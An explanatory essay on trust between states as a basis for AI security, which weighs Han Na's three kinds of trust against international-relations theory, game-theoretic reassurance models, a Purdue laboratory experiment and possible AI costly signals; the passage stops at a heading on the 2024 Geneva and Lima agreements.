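# Trust between states as a basis for global AI security, and how it fits with American, European and Chinese regulation

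## What is a trust-based approach to AI security, and what does it mean for one state to trust another?

A trust-based approach to AI security holds that governments can manage the dangers of advanced AI only if they build trust in one another. AI security means protection against serious harm from AI, whether through misuse, attack, accident or loss of control. Much of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, but a stolen or malfunctioning one could do damage almost anywhere. Each government therefore has a stake in how careful the others are. No higher authority can force states to be careful, and a government that restricts its own companies has no guarantee that a rival will do the same.

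Han (2024) proposed a trust-based approach to AI security, under that name, in *China promotes coordination of AI governance*, a short opinion article published in July 2024 in China Daily Global, a state-owned English-language newspaper. Han Na is an associate professor at the People's Public Security University of China, which trains police officers, and executive director of its International Governance Research Center for Cyberspace. The article cites no scholarship and examines no case in detail. But the three kinds of trust it names correspond roughly to distinctions that international relations scholars have debated for some twenty years, and their work helps show which parts of the proposal are sound.

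### Han Na's proposal

Han begins by arguing that AI develops faster than the institutions that should govern it. Governments and companies also want different things from AI, their policies differ, and poor countries lag behind rich ones in research and use. Han adds that Western economies, led by the United States and the EU, compete to set AI policy and form alliances around it, which puts obstacles in the way of others. This part of the diagnosis is lopsided, because Han counts China among the economies that have issued AI rules but gives it no part in the rivalry.

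The remedy is trust between states, which Han divides into three kinds. Rational trust rests on interests and strategy, as each government considers its own advantage when deciding whether to rely on another. Han calls this the "fundamental consideration and prerequisite" for trust in AI security. Value trust rests on shared feeling, culture and ideas, and supplies a guiding philosophy. Environmental trust rests on communication mechanisms and systems of governance, which give governments channels and safeguards.

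Han lists rational trust as one of the three kinds, but the printed text has "national trust" where its definition should be. Elsewhere in the article, "national trust" means trust between states as a whole, so this is most likely a slip in translation or editing. *Global AI governance* (2024), an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The News, later repeated the scheme with national trust as the general heading and rational, value-based and environmental trust beneath it, which supports reading the definition as one of rational trust.

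Han also proposes that governments work in stages, starting with unified technical standards and ethical norms, better protection of data and privacy, and public participation and supervision. They would then build on these by setting up ways to assess and respond to risks, seeking a consensus on mutual trust, and strengthening value trust and environmental trust. Rational trust would come last and grow gradually.

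This order is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because rational trust is a prerequisite in one passage and a late product in another. Perhaps Han means that a little rational trust has to exist at the start and the rest builds with practice, since the article describes governance and trust as continuously interacting. Even so, the first step would be very hard, because governments that distrust each other would have to agree on unified standards before they had any of the practice that should make agreement easier.

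The arrangement would operate within the United Nations framework. The General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. Han does not say which UN body should do what.

### What "security" covers in Chinese

Han's English text uses the term "AI security", which almost certainly corresponds to the Chinese *anquan*, a word for both safety and security. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes the confusion this causes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024). He explains that English speakers who say "AI safety" often mean extreme risks, such as a system that escapes human control, while *anquan* can cover those risks and a much broader range, from the hacking of AI models to politically sensitive content.

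The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". It occurs twice in the Chinese name of a draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The American translators rendered it as part of "cybersecurity" in one place and as "safety" in the other. They also noted that the draft deals mainly with content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power.

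There is disagreement about how far the Chinese and Western meanings overlap. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville warns against assuming that they have converged. Colville reports that standards released by China's internet regulator in March 2025 list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample test questions that treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

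Other Chinese documents suggest the opposite. In July 2024, the month of Han's article, the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appeared in a passage on public emergencies, next to food and drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan infers that the leadership meant large-scale dangers to the public, since a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. A year later, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that a new Chinese standards roadmap showed growing concern about loss of control over AI and about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download.

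So Chinese officials worry about many of the same dangers as their Western counterparts, but they also use the word *anquan* to cover political control. Two governments could sign the same sentence about AI *anquan* and believe they had promised different things. Each might later accuse the other of bad faith when the problem was ambiguous drafting. Han's first step, unified standards, would require agreement on which meaning applies, but Han does not raise the question.

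### Trust in machines is a separate matter

Writing about AI often uses the word "trust", but usually not to describe relations between governments. The UN resolution that Han cites calls for "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI systems. In that sense, a trustworthy system is a product that dependably does what its makers promise. The Chinese scholars Wang and Liu, in *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, doubt that "trust" is the right word for people's attitude to such a system. They call this attitude functional reliance, which rests on expectations about performance.

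Public trust in AI is another kind of trust, the confidence of citizens and customers that companies and regulators have the technology under control. Lawmakers often treat it as a goal of domestic law. Wang (2026), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* for a dedicated Chinese AI statute with building trust as its central purpose, covering algorithms, data, the parties involved and governance.

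These meanings are easy to confuse. Xiao (2025), in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, quotes the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who argues that the United States and China will be unable to do anything together unless highly advanced AI systems carry "common trust standards". His argument makes cooperation between governments depend on standards for AI systems. Trust in the systems and trust between governments are connected, since a government will not use a rival's software if it suspects the rival of planting hidden functions in it. But two governments could certify the same chatbot as reliable and still expect each other to cheat on a limit to dangerous research.

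Han's proposal has the same weakness. It lists privacy protection, public participation and social supervision among the foundations of trust between states. These may well be good domestic policies, but Han doesn't explain how citizens' confidence in an AI service would lead one government to trust another.

### How scholars define trust between states

Scholars of international relations long gave trust little systematic study. Realists, who explain world politics by power and the lack of any authority above states, took the absence of trust between states for granted. In *Trust in International Relations*, Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma (2018) date serious study of the subject to the 2000s and divide it into three approaches, which treat trust as a calculation, a social bond or a psychological disposition.

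Under a definition broad enough for most of this work, one state trusts another when its government is willing to leave itself open to harm by the other because it expects the other to keep its commitments. For example, a government that halts the training of a powerful model because a rival has promised to do the same will fall behind if the rival cheats. Scholars disagree about what could justify taking that risk, and about how an outsider could tell that a government had taken it out of trust.

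On the calculating view, trust is a kind of risk-taking. The government that halts has worked out that its rival has its own reasons to halt, perhaps because it fears the same accident, and bets that it will. The American political scientist Aaron Hoffman has a stricter definition, in which to trust is to expect that the other will "do what is right". Haukkala and colleagues describe his approach as fiduciary, after the legal term for someone with a duty to look after another's interests. The two views lead to the same expectation as long as keeping its promise is in the rival's interest. If cheating becomes advantageous, a government that has only calculated should expect the rival to cheat, whereas one that trusts in Hoffman's sense still expects the rival to keep its promise because it made one.

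Brian Rathbun, another American political scientist, divides trust more finely, into three kinds. Strategic trust rests on information about the other side's interests and matches the calculating view. Moralistic trust rests on a belief that the other side is honest, whatever its interests. Generalized trust extends that belief to others at large. Rathbun's chapter *Anarchical social capital* (2011) describes it as a default readiness to trust others unless there is specific information against doing so. A government with generalized trust can still distrust a particular state that has broken its word.

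Rathbun cautions that even generalized trust may not lead to cooperation if the consequences of a breach would be dramatic, because a government can think well of a partner and still be unable to risk being wrong. So when a state fears a catastrophe from AI, its refusal to join an agreement does not by itself prove distrust.

All of these definitions locate trust in a government's beliefs, which outsiders cannot see. Keating and Ruzicka (2014), in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, therefore look at conduct. They reject three common signs of trust: that states cooperate, that their leaders use the language of trust, and that they accept vulnerability after calculating the risk. They look instead at whether a state hedges, meaning that it keeps protections in place in case the other side breaks its word. They infer a trusting relationship when a state drops such protections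 or declines to adopt them. The usual signs would suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union had a trusting relationship at times when Keating and Ruzicka judge that they did not. Their example of a developing trusting relationship is the alliance between the United States and Japan.

Under their test, agreements and praise between governments are not enough to show trust, because governments offer both for many reasons. The test is hard to apply, though, because some hedges, especially espionage, are secret, and a state may lack a hedge only because it cannot afford one.

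Deborah Larson, who works on the psychology of foreign policy, examines mistaken distrust between states in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997). She defines a missed opportunity as a case in which both sides would have preferred an available agreement to no agreement. She argues that such cases arise because policy-makers misread an opponent's motives and dismiss its cooperative proposals. Leaders may also have domestic reasons to encourage distrust, since an external enemy helps to justify their rule. States can overcome mistaken distrust through a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk, or through unilateral concessions within a consistent policy.

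Larson's work supports Han's diagnosis better than the rest of this work does. Governments that misread one another can lose agreements that would have benefited both, and better trust would recover some of them. This argument holds only where the distrust is unfounded. A government that correctly believes its rival will cheat gains nothing from becoming more trusting, and Han offers no way to tell the two situations apart.

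A further complication is who does the trusting. Nicholas Wheeler, a British scholar, holds that face-to-face meetings can turn calculation into a bond so secure that two leaders stop weighing the risk of betrayal. In a review with the same title as Wheeler's book, *Trusting Enemies*, van de Wetering (2018) points out that such bonds transfer poorly to other people. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev, but his successor George H. W. Bush was less trusting, and officials around the leaders in Wheeler's cases often disagreed with them. A warm summit is therefore weak evidence of trust between states. An understanding on AI would have to survive changes of leader, and would depend on intelligence services and regulators who did not attend the meetings.

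### Where Han's three kinds fit

Rational trust corresponds to Rathbun's strategic trust and to the calculating view of trust as a bet on interests. Some scholars would not call this trust. Van de Wetering cites Torsten Michel, who sees strategic trust as only an everyday decision to take a risk and rely on someone. The objection resembles Wang and Liu's point about machines. If a government relies on a rival only because it has worked out what the rival will do, "reliance" may be an adequate word for the relationship. Reliance of that kind could still support a good deal of cooperation on AI security, so Han's "prerequisite" is compatible with deep suspicion between states.

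Value trust comes closest to Hoffman's expectation that the other will do what is right and to Rathbun's moralistic trust. The match is imperfect because Han bases value trust on shared culture and feeling, while a state can believe a partner is honest without sharing its culture. A shared political identity does not guarantee trust either. In her study of the United States and India, in the volume she edited with Haukkala and Vuorelma, Van de Wetering found that distrust persisted between the two democracies throughout the Cold War, even when no immediate crisis was in sight. Under Han's category, we would expect the two to trust each other, so this finding is discouraging for states with no shared political identity.

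Han treats rational trust and value trust as separate types. Balzacq (2022), in *Renewing the Study of Trust in World Politics*, argues that the cognitive and emotional sides of trust are better understood as two dimensions of a single relationship, present in varying degrees. If Balzacq is right, it would make little sense for a government to plan to finish strengthening one before starting on the other.

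Environmental trust fits worst, because it is hard to say who is being trusted. A channel or a committee is part of the setting in which governments come to trust or distrust each other. Scholars disagree sharply about what such settings do. Hoffman's *Building Trust* (2006) argues that trusting relationships need institutions that reduce the consequences of betrayal. Its evidence comes from the founding of the United States, the growth of the European Community and talks over water in the Middle East. Governments fear domination by outsiders and attack from opponents at home, so they trust when an agreement guarantees them a voice in joint decisions and gives them something to show their domestic critics. Han similarly puts channels and rules before deeper trust.

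*Before Hegemony* (Rathbun, 2011) argues for the reverse order, in which states already have some generalized trust when they build international security organisations. If this is right, Han's plan relies on institutions to produce the trust that states need in order to build them.

Scholars also disagree about whether institutions are evidence of trust between states. In *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, Stiles studied Europe's very small states and their larger partners over several centuries. Most of the small states hedged by accepting only arrangements with opt-out clauses, sunset provisions that end an agreement on a set date, and heavy involvement in joint decisions. Stiles concludes that trust is neither essential for cooperation nor a guarantee of safety. Stiles treats involvement in joint decisions as a protection against misplaced trust, whereas Hoffman describes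 almost the same thing as a foundation of trust.

Both readings can be right at different times. A guaranteed voice makes betrayal less harmful, and a government that feels safer may later give up other protections. Keating and Ruzicka would count only that later step as trust. Han's "safeguards" could lead to trust in this way or remain a substitute for it, and we can't tell which has happened by counting institutions.

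### A hotline between two states that spy on each other

The differences show in a hypothetical case where two rival states have set up a hotline for AI incidents but still spy on each other. A frontier model owned by a company in the first state begins attacking the second state's power grid. The first government calls the second to say that it did not order the attack and is trying to stop it.

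The case is only partly invented. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Writers at Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, had earlier imagined a call to Beijing after an American autonomous weapon lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, to explain that whatever the weapon was doing was unintended. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, also describes a case in which a group outside any government's control steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

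In Han's terms, environmental trust is present as soon as the line opens, because the two states then have a way to communicate. That is a low bar, since the line could go unused for years or carry lies. A narrow form of rational trust is present too. Neither state wants a war over a malfunction, so the second government has some reason to believe the caller, though it knows that a state that *had* ordered the attack would make the same call. Value trust need not be present.

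Hoffman's standard is harder to meet. The second government would have to believe that the caller is telling the truth because it regards honesty on this line as an obligation. If it believes the call only after its spies have confirmed the story, it is relying on the spies. By Keating and Ruzicka's test the answer is plainer still: the espionage is a hedge, neither side has dropped it, and the relationship is cooperative without being trusting. (Allies spy on each other as well, so a sensible version of the test would ask which protections a state keeps and what they cost, since almost no state gives up all of them.)

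Generalized trust is a hopeful view of other states in general, so it doesn't settle whether to trust a particular one. A government with this view may still check on a particular state, and Rathbun sees no contradiction in that. Larson's work is relevant when one government warns another about an incident. If the second government has already decided that its rival always lies, it may dismiss a true warning and strike back, even though both sides would have preferred to contain the incident together. Spying can help if it shows that the warning was honest. A record of honest warnings about minor faults would help more, because each one tests good faith when little is at stake.

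Under the broad definition, whether a hotline call involves trust depends on how the government receiving it responds, not on the hotline's existence. If that government holds its fire for an hour because of the call, it has risked harm because it expects the caller to keep its word, and to that extent it trusts the caller. If it waits only until its own sensors confirm the caller's account, the call has provided little more than information.

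People who favour such channels often expect no more from them than this. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary" at present. He argues that talks should build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology and its risks, not in its intentions. American officials cannot take a Chinese assurance at face value, but in a long conversation they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (CISS, 2026), a podcast from a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also acknowledges that mutual trust is lacking and suggests that keeping channels open may itself be a way of managing risk. Both positions accept Han's environmental element but don't depend on the claim that governance must rest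 on trust.

### What the proposal leaves open

The largest gap in Han's proposal is that it gives governments no way to check whether others are keeping their international commitments. The closest he comes is calling for "effective risk assessment and response mechanisms" and for social supervision, but both are directed at the technology or its developers. Suppose states agreed not to train models above a certain level of capability without safeguards, and a laboratory in one of them did so in secret. The proposal does not give inspectors access to the laboratory, require its government to report, or name anyone who could judge a complaint.

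Han also does not explain how the approach would be enforced, including what the other states could do after a breach, whether they might suspend their own obligations, or how the offender could regain its standing. Losing its partners' confidence could serve as a penalty for a state that cheats, as a defender of the approach might argue, but only if the partners find out, which requires checking whether states comply. Rational trust also requires checking, because a government needs information about another's conduct to judge its interests and reliability.

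The article also leaves out practical details, such as which AI risks come first, whether military systems are included, and how much trust each form of cooperation would require. A hotline requires very little trust, and a shared library of tests for dangerous capabilities requires somewhat more. A joint limit on training would require much more, because a government could suffer serious losses if its rival cheated. Han refers to trust among "parties" and "stakeholders" but doesn't specify whether these include companies, which build the frontier models and would have to carry out most of what governments promised.

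## Can rivals that distrust each other build trust by what they do?

Han's article doesn't explain how a government that suspects a rival could begin to trust it. Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and some think that actions can build trust when promises fail. If a government takes a step that a hostile state would consider too great a sacrifice, its rival can treat that as some evidence that the government isn't hostile.

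### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, two states that would both prefer peace end up in conflict because neither can be sure what the other wants. A state that builds weapons to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they build weapons too, and the first state sees this as hostility. John Herz and Herbert Butterfield described the pattern in the early 1950s, and Robert Jervis developed it in the 1970s. Europe before 1914 is a common example. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary at the time, later argued that each side had interpreted the other's arms purchases as hostile acts.

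The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model the dilemma as a "stag hunt", after a story told by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner will go after the hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A government often can't tell whether its rival has the preferences of a stag hunter or a cheat.

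Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "mistrust" to mean doubt about a rival's preferences. They distinguish it from misperception, where a state observes the other's actions inaccurately, and from misunderstanding, where a state doesn't know how the other has perceived its own past actions. Taiwan illustrates misunderstanding, because the American and Chinese governments each thought that the other had changed its position and that its own had stayed the same. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said that his country's policy on Taiwan had not changed and that China's had. His Chinese counterpart blamed Taiwanese separatists and outside forces for changing the status quo.

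### How much trust does cooperation take?

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how much confidence a state needs. Two states each decide whether to halt a dangerous line of AI research (cooperate) or continue it in secret (defect). A trustworthy state would rather halt together with its rival than cheat it, and an untrustworthy state has the opposite preference.

| Outcome | Value to a trustworthy state | Value to an untrustworthy state |
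|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The untrustworthy state always defects, since defecting gets it 5 rather than 4 if the other state cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. The trustworthy state's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. It can expect 4*p* if it cooperates and 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, if it defects. It therefore cooperates when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, which means when *p* is at least one half.

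For a trustworthy state with any other payoffs, let *R* be the value of mutual cooperation, *T* the value of exploiting the other, *P* the value of mutual defection and *S* the value of being exploited. The state cooperates when

*p* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)].

The term *P* − *S* is what a state loses if it cooperates and its rival does not. The term *R* − *T* is what it gains by returning the rival's cooperation instead of exploiting it. In the example both are 1, which gives one half. Now suppose that a rival's secret breakthrough would be a disaster, so that being exploited is worth −9 instead of 0. The threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. This puts a number on Rathbun's caution about breaches with dramatic consequences. (Inspection can lower the threshold if it gives warning before the loss is complete.)

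A trustworthy rival may still defect out of fear, so a rival is less likely to cooperate than to be trustworthy. To cooperate, each state has to trust the other and believe that the other trusts it.

### Kydd's theory of reassurance

The American political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how two trustworthy states could escape this trap. His theory is a version of the calculating view, because it treats trust as one state's estimate of the probability that the other is trustworthy. Each state knows its own motives but not its rival's. Friendly statements reveal little, since an untrustworthy state would make them too. A trustworthy state needs to send a costly signal, an act that shows good intentions because it involves a sacrifice that a state with bad intentions would not make.

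In the example, suppose that both states are defecting and that the receiver of a signal will cooperate once it is convinced the sender is trustworthy. A trustworthy sender then cooperates too, which raises its payoff from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. An untrustworthy sender exploits the receiver, which raises its payoff from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. The signal therefore separates the two only if sending it lowers a trustworthy state's payoff by less than 3 and an untrustworthy state's by more than 4.

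To build trust, a signal has to hurt a state with bad intentions more than it hurts one with good intentions. If sending it lowered every state's payoff by 3.5, only untrustworthy states would send it, because they gain more from being believed. Scrapping long-range missiles, by contrast, might lower the payoff by 2 for a state that never planned to attack anyone and by 5 for a state that did.

Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Cooperating first is such a risk, because the other side may take advantage of it. Both kinds of state lose the same amount if that happens. But if the other side cooperates too, a trustworthy state gets the outcome it likes best, while an untrustworthy state gets less than it would have by exploiting the other side (4 instead of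 5 in the example).

Kydd modeled this as a game in which two states make the same choice twice, and the first round can matter less or more than the second. Yoder and Haynes (2021), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, explain what happens when the states start with little trust. If the first round is trivial, an untrustworthy state will often cooperate in it to win confidence that it can exploit later, so its cooperation proves little. If the first round matters too much, even a trustworthy state is afraid to cooperate. Between these extremes is a range in which trustworthy states cooperate and untrustworthy ones defect. The first round then shows which states are trustworthy, and two trustworthy states can cooperate in the second with confidence.

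High initial trust creates a different danger, because a trustworthy state is then willing to cooperate in the second round even though it learned nothing about its rival in the first. An untrustworthy rival can behave well early on and cheat when more is at stake.

Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. His later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), identifies the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as the first important costly signal. Gorbachev made concessions to get it, including giving up the SS-23 missile and dropping his demand that the treaty be tied to limits on American missile defence. A Soviet government that still hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have lost more from these concessions than one that wanted to end an expensive arms race. The case fits the theory but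 doesn't prove it, because the Soviet Union badly needed to cut military spending and Western officials could also have read the concessions as a sign of exhaustion.

### The pessimists' objection

Offensive realists, such as the American scholar John Mearsheimer, think that states can never be certain of each other's intentions and have to compete for power in case the worst is true. They object that a concession is almost never the right size to show that a state is trustworthy. A meaningful concession is too dangerous even for a trustworthy state when states feel insecure, but carries so little risk when they feel safe that an untrustworthy state will make it too. Critics of reassurance call this the Goldilocks problem.

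In Kydd's model, a trustworthy state gives up nothing it wants by not exploiting its rival, but an untrustworthy state does, so the trustworthy state will always accept somewhat higher stakes. There is therefore some range of first steps that only a trustworthy state would take, however deep the distrust. With less trust, the first step just has to be smaller. Yoder and Haynes think this refutes offensive realism as an account of rational states, because a rational government can't ignore the information that such a step provides. They accept that offensive realism may still describe how people actually behave.

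The reply assumes that both states understand the situation they are in. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) drops that assumption. In its model, neither state is sure whether military technology favours attack or defence, and each receives slightly inaccurate information about it. A state will defect if its information clearly shows that technology favours attack. A state with slightly more reassuring information knows that its rival's may be slightly worse, expects the rival to defect, and so defects too. The same reasoning then applies to a state with still more reassuring information, and so on until no state cooperates. This happens even when each state is certain that the other would return its cooperation. In one of the simplest cases, the result holds if the threshold for cooperating is above one half.

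In Acharya and Ramsay's model, talking beforehand often does not help the states. Yoder and Haynes point out that the model lets states only talk, which requires no sacrifice, so it does not refute Kydd's argument about acts that do. The model is still a warning for AI, because nobody knows how much advanced systems will favour attackers over defenders, and two cautious governments could both prepare for the worst.

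A more recent objection comes from Yoder (2026), who argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state has a strong reason to cooperate whatever its aims. Stronger states may hold it back if it reveals hostile aims while it is still weak, whereas cooperating for now lets it pursue those aims later from a better position. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers had such trouble judging China in the early 2000s. China's cooperation with American-led institutions was equally consistent with good intentions and with hostile aims it was waiting to pursue.

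The same difficulty would arise in AI if one state lagged behind and expected to catch up. Its restraint today would be weak evidence of how it would act with the best models in the world. This objection is harder to answer than the Goldilocks problem, since it doesn't depend on governments being irrational. A signal could answer it only by binding the state once it is stronger, and such commitments are difficult to make.

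### What happened in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's game with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University in the United States. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. The computer paired the players at random and assigned each a type, trustworthy or untrustworthy. Players knew their own type and the chance that a partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three.

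In the second round, a trustworthy player received $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting a partner, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing if the partner exploited them. For untrustworthy players, the first two amounts were reversed. First-round payments were these amounts multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed whether the partner was trustworthy and stated how confident they were. A correct guess earned $0.50.

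The experiment produced the effects that Kydd predicted. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first round had medium stakes. As the first-round stakes rose, trustworthy and untrustworthy players both cooperated less in that round, and a cooperative move became better evidence of good intentions. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also gained more trust from a cooperative move when the stakes were higher.

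But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicted, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured it. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that every trustworthy pair would cooperate in the second round. The highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent across all levels of trust taken together, and 54 per cent with high initial trust and well-chosen stakes.

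Initial trust mattered a great deal. When it was low, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. This is partly because lower trust narrows the range of first-round stakes that can separate trustworthy players from untrustworthy ones. With the experiment's payments and a one-in-three chance that a partner is trustworthy, the first round's stakes can be anywhere from about two thirds of the second round's to twice as high. With a one-in-ten chance, they have to be between 20 and 25 per cent of the second round's. A suitable first step still exists, as Kydd argued, but two governments would be unlikely to find it.

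Many players were also more suspicious than the evidence justified. Trustworthy players defected in the first round 43 per cent of the time in conditions where cooperating was the rational choice, given how the others were playing. In one such condition, with high trust, cooperation earned an average of $0.91 and defection $0.65. The players who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

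Students playing for small sums are a weak guide to how ministers would behave. Yoder and Haynes suggest that policymakers may reason more carefully, which would bring real cooperation closer to the model. But cooperation was also easier in the laboratory than in diplomacy, because players knew the exact odds that a partner was trustworthy and saw every move accurately. Governments have neither advantage. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when states deal with each other repeatedly, a single misread friendly act can lead to a long conflict if the state that made it doesn't know it was misread. This can happen even between two peaceful states, and even when mistakes are very rare.

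### A signal can divide the people it is meant to reassure

In Kydd's theory, a costly act means the same to everyone who sees it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested this assumption in two survey experiments that asked members of the American public about the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. A costly signal was most likely to change the minds of those who least needed reassurance. People accepted evidence that fitted their existing beliefs and dismissed evidence that did not, so the signal divided opinion further.

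This makes the low-trust problem worse. A concession may persuade officials who already favoured talks without changing the minds of the hawks, who are the ones with objections and may even treat it as a trick. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a government needs to know something about the outlook of the people it is trying to reach. Their respondents were ordinary citizens, and intelligence officers with access to better information might respond differently. But citizens elect the legislators who have to approve a treaty, and if a government has persuaded only its supporters in the other country, those supporters may lose the next election.

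### When the signal is a domestic decision

Kydd's solution requires a frightened government to expose itself slightly to its rival. Domestic policy may be a safer place to start. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises an argument by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors that domestic decisions are often better than steps such as arms reductions for building trust between rivals. Such decisions can reveal what a government wants abroad without giving an untrustworthy rival a chance to take advantage.

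The value of many domestic decisions depends little on what foreigners do. A government that frees political prisoners because it wants a more open society gets most of the benefit whatever its rival does, whereas one that cuts its missiles is worse off if its rival keeps building them. For such a reform, *P* − *S* in the threshold formula shrinks towards zero, and so does the amount of trust the government needs before it acts. The government also has less need to find a first step of exactly the right size, because even a large reform doesn't leave it exposed.

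On this view, the Gorbachev case begins earlier, with his reforms at home. In the mid-1980s Ronald Reagan's officials believed that the Soviet Union had violated every arms agreement it had signed, so arms control was a poor place to start building trust. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, loosened censorship and legalised some private business. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. Gorbachev had his own reasons for these reforms and showed little fear that the West would exploit them. The reforms impressed Western leaders, and before the two sides signed the missile treaty in December 1987, George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, had reported from Moscow that the country was changing.

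A domestic decision works as a signal only if observers connect it with what the government wants abroad, and whether they do depends on who they are. The decision doesn't have to be liberal. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried that the coup's leader, Park Chung-hee, might side with the communists because he had once had ties to them. His crackdown on communists at home reassured them. Washington initially withheld recognition and aid, and Park's government acted without waiting for anything in return.

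The historical evidence for this argument is suggestive. In the Soviet case, reforms, summits and arms talks overlapped, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, the argument points to something a government can do while it can't risk a concession abroad.

### Which AI measures would be costly signals?

An AI measure would pass Kydd's test if it required a much greater sacrifice from a state that planned to exploit its rival than from one that did not, and if the rival could see that the sacrifice had been made. Nobody has measured such sacrifices for AI policy, so any judgement about particular measures is an inference from the theory.

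Like Gorbachev's reforms, domestic safety laws benefit a country even if its rival does nothing, because they make its developers guard against accidents. But rivals can learn little from them about how a government would use its power, because a state that hopes to dominate others with AI also wants its models to be secure and under control, and would pass much the same laws. The laws do show that the government takes accidents seriously, which may be enough for a narrow agreement on accidents. In a race, their benefit also depends partly on what rivals do, because a law that slows a country's companies puts it at a greater disadvantage if foreign companies speed up.

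Another difficulty, which Yoder notes, is that a state often can't tell which concern lies behind another's cooperative act. Because *anquan* covers so much, an American official may put a strict Chinese rule down to censorship. A Chinese official could likewise dismiss an American safety law as a favour to large companies that can afford to comply. A law would be more convincing if it covered military and intelligence laboratories, or if the government enforced it against a leading national company and accepted the delay. An aggressive government would lose a lot by doing either.

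Published tests are weaker signals. If a government or company chooses which models to test and which results to release, an untrustworthy state gives up almost nothing by publishing. It can release good results for a commercial chatbot and say nothing about a more powerful system. Results that show dangerous abilities can even work as a threat, since a model that can break into networks is useful to an attacker. Tests are more informative when someone else chooses them, or when they reveal a fault that the government would have preferred to hide. Honestly reporting such a fault does the state some harm, and a state that relied on secrecy would be less willing to accept that.

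Limits on military use most resemble arms reductions, and a state planning to attack would lose the most from them. They also share the main weakness of arms reductions, since a trustworthy state that gives up a useful weapon is more exposed to its rival and to third countries. In the terms of the example, an aggressive state might lose 6 from a broad ban on military AI and a peaceful one 4, in which case neither would send the signal. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches has the opposite problem. Even an aggressive government gives up little by making it, since it doesn't want a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. The promise may prevent an accident, but it is poor evidence of good intentions.

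More useful signals would lie between these two. A state could give up a specific offensive use of AI that matters to its military but not to its survival, such as autonomous attacks on civilian power grids. Its rival would still struggle to verify that it had kept its word, because engineers can copy or alter software in secret. Leaders also face less backlash at home for breaking an assurance than for backing down from a threat, since voters rarely punish toughness towards a rival. The domestic measures are therefore a more realistic start for states with very little trust. A government could bind its own military laboratories by law, let its rival see what it sacrifices to enforce that law, and propose a joint limit once the rival had reason to take the offer seriously.

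## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and how much trust does it need?

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, to hold a dialogue on AI, and to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In November 2026 an American official reported a further agreement that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these agreements is a treaty or limits the models either country may build. The two governments describe several of them differently.

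### Geneva and Lima, 2024

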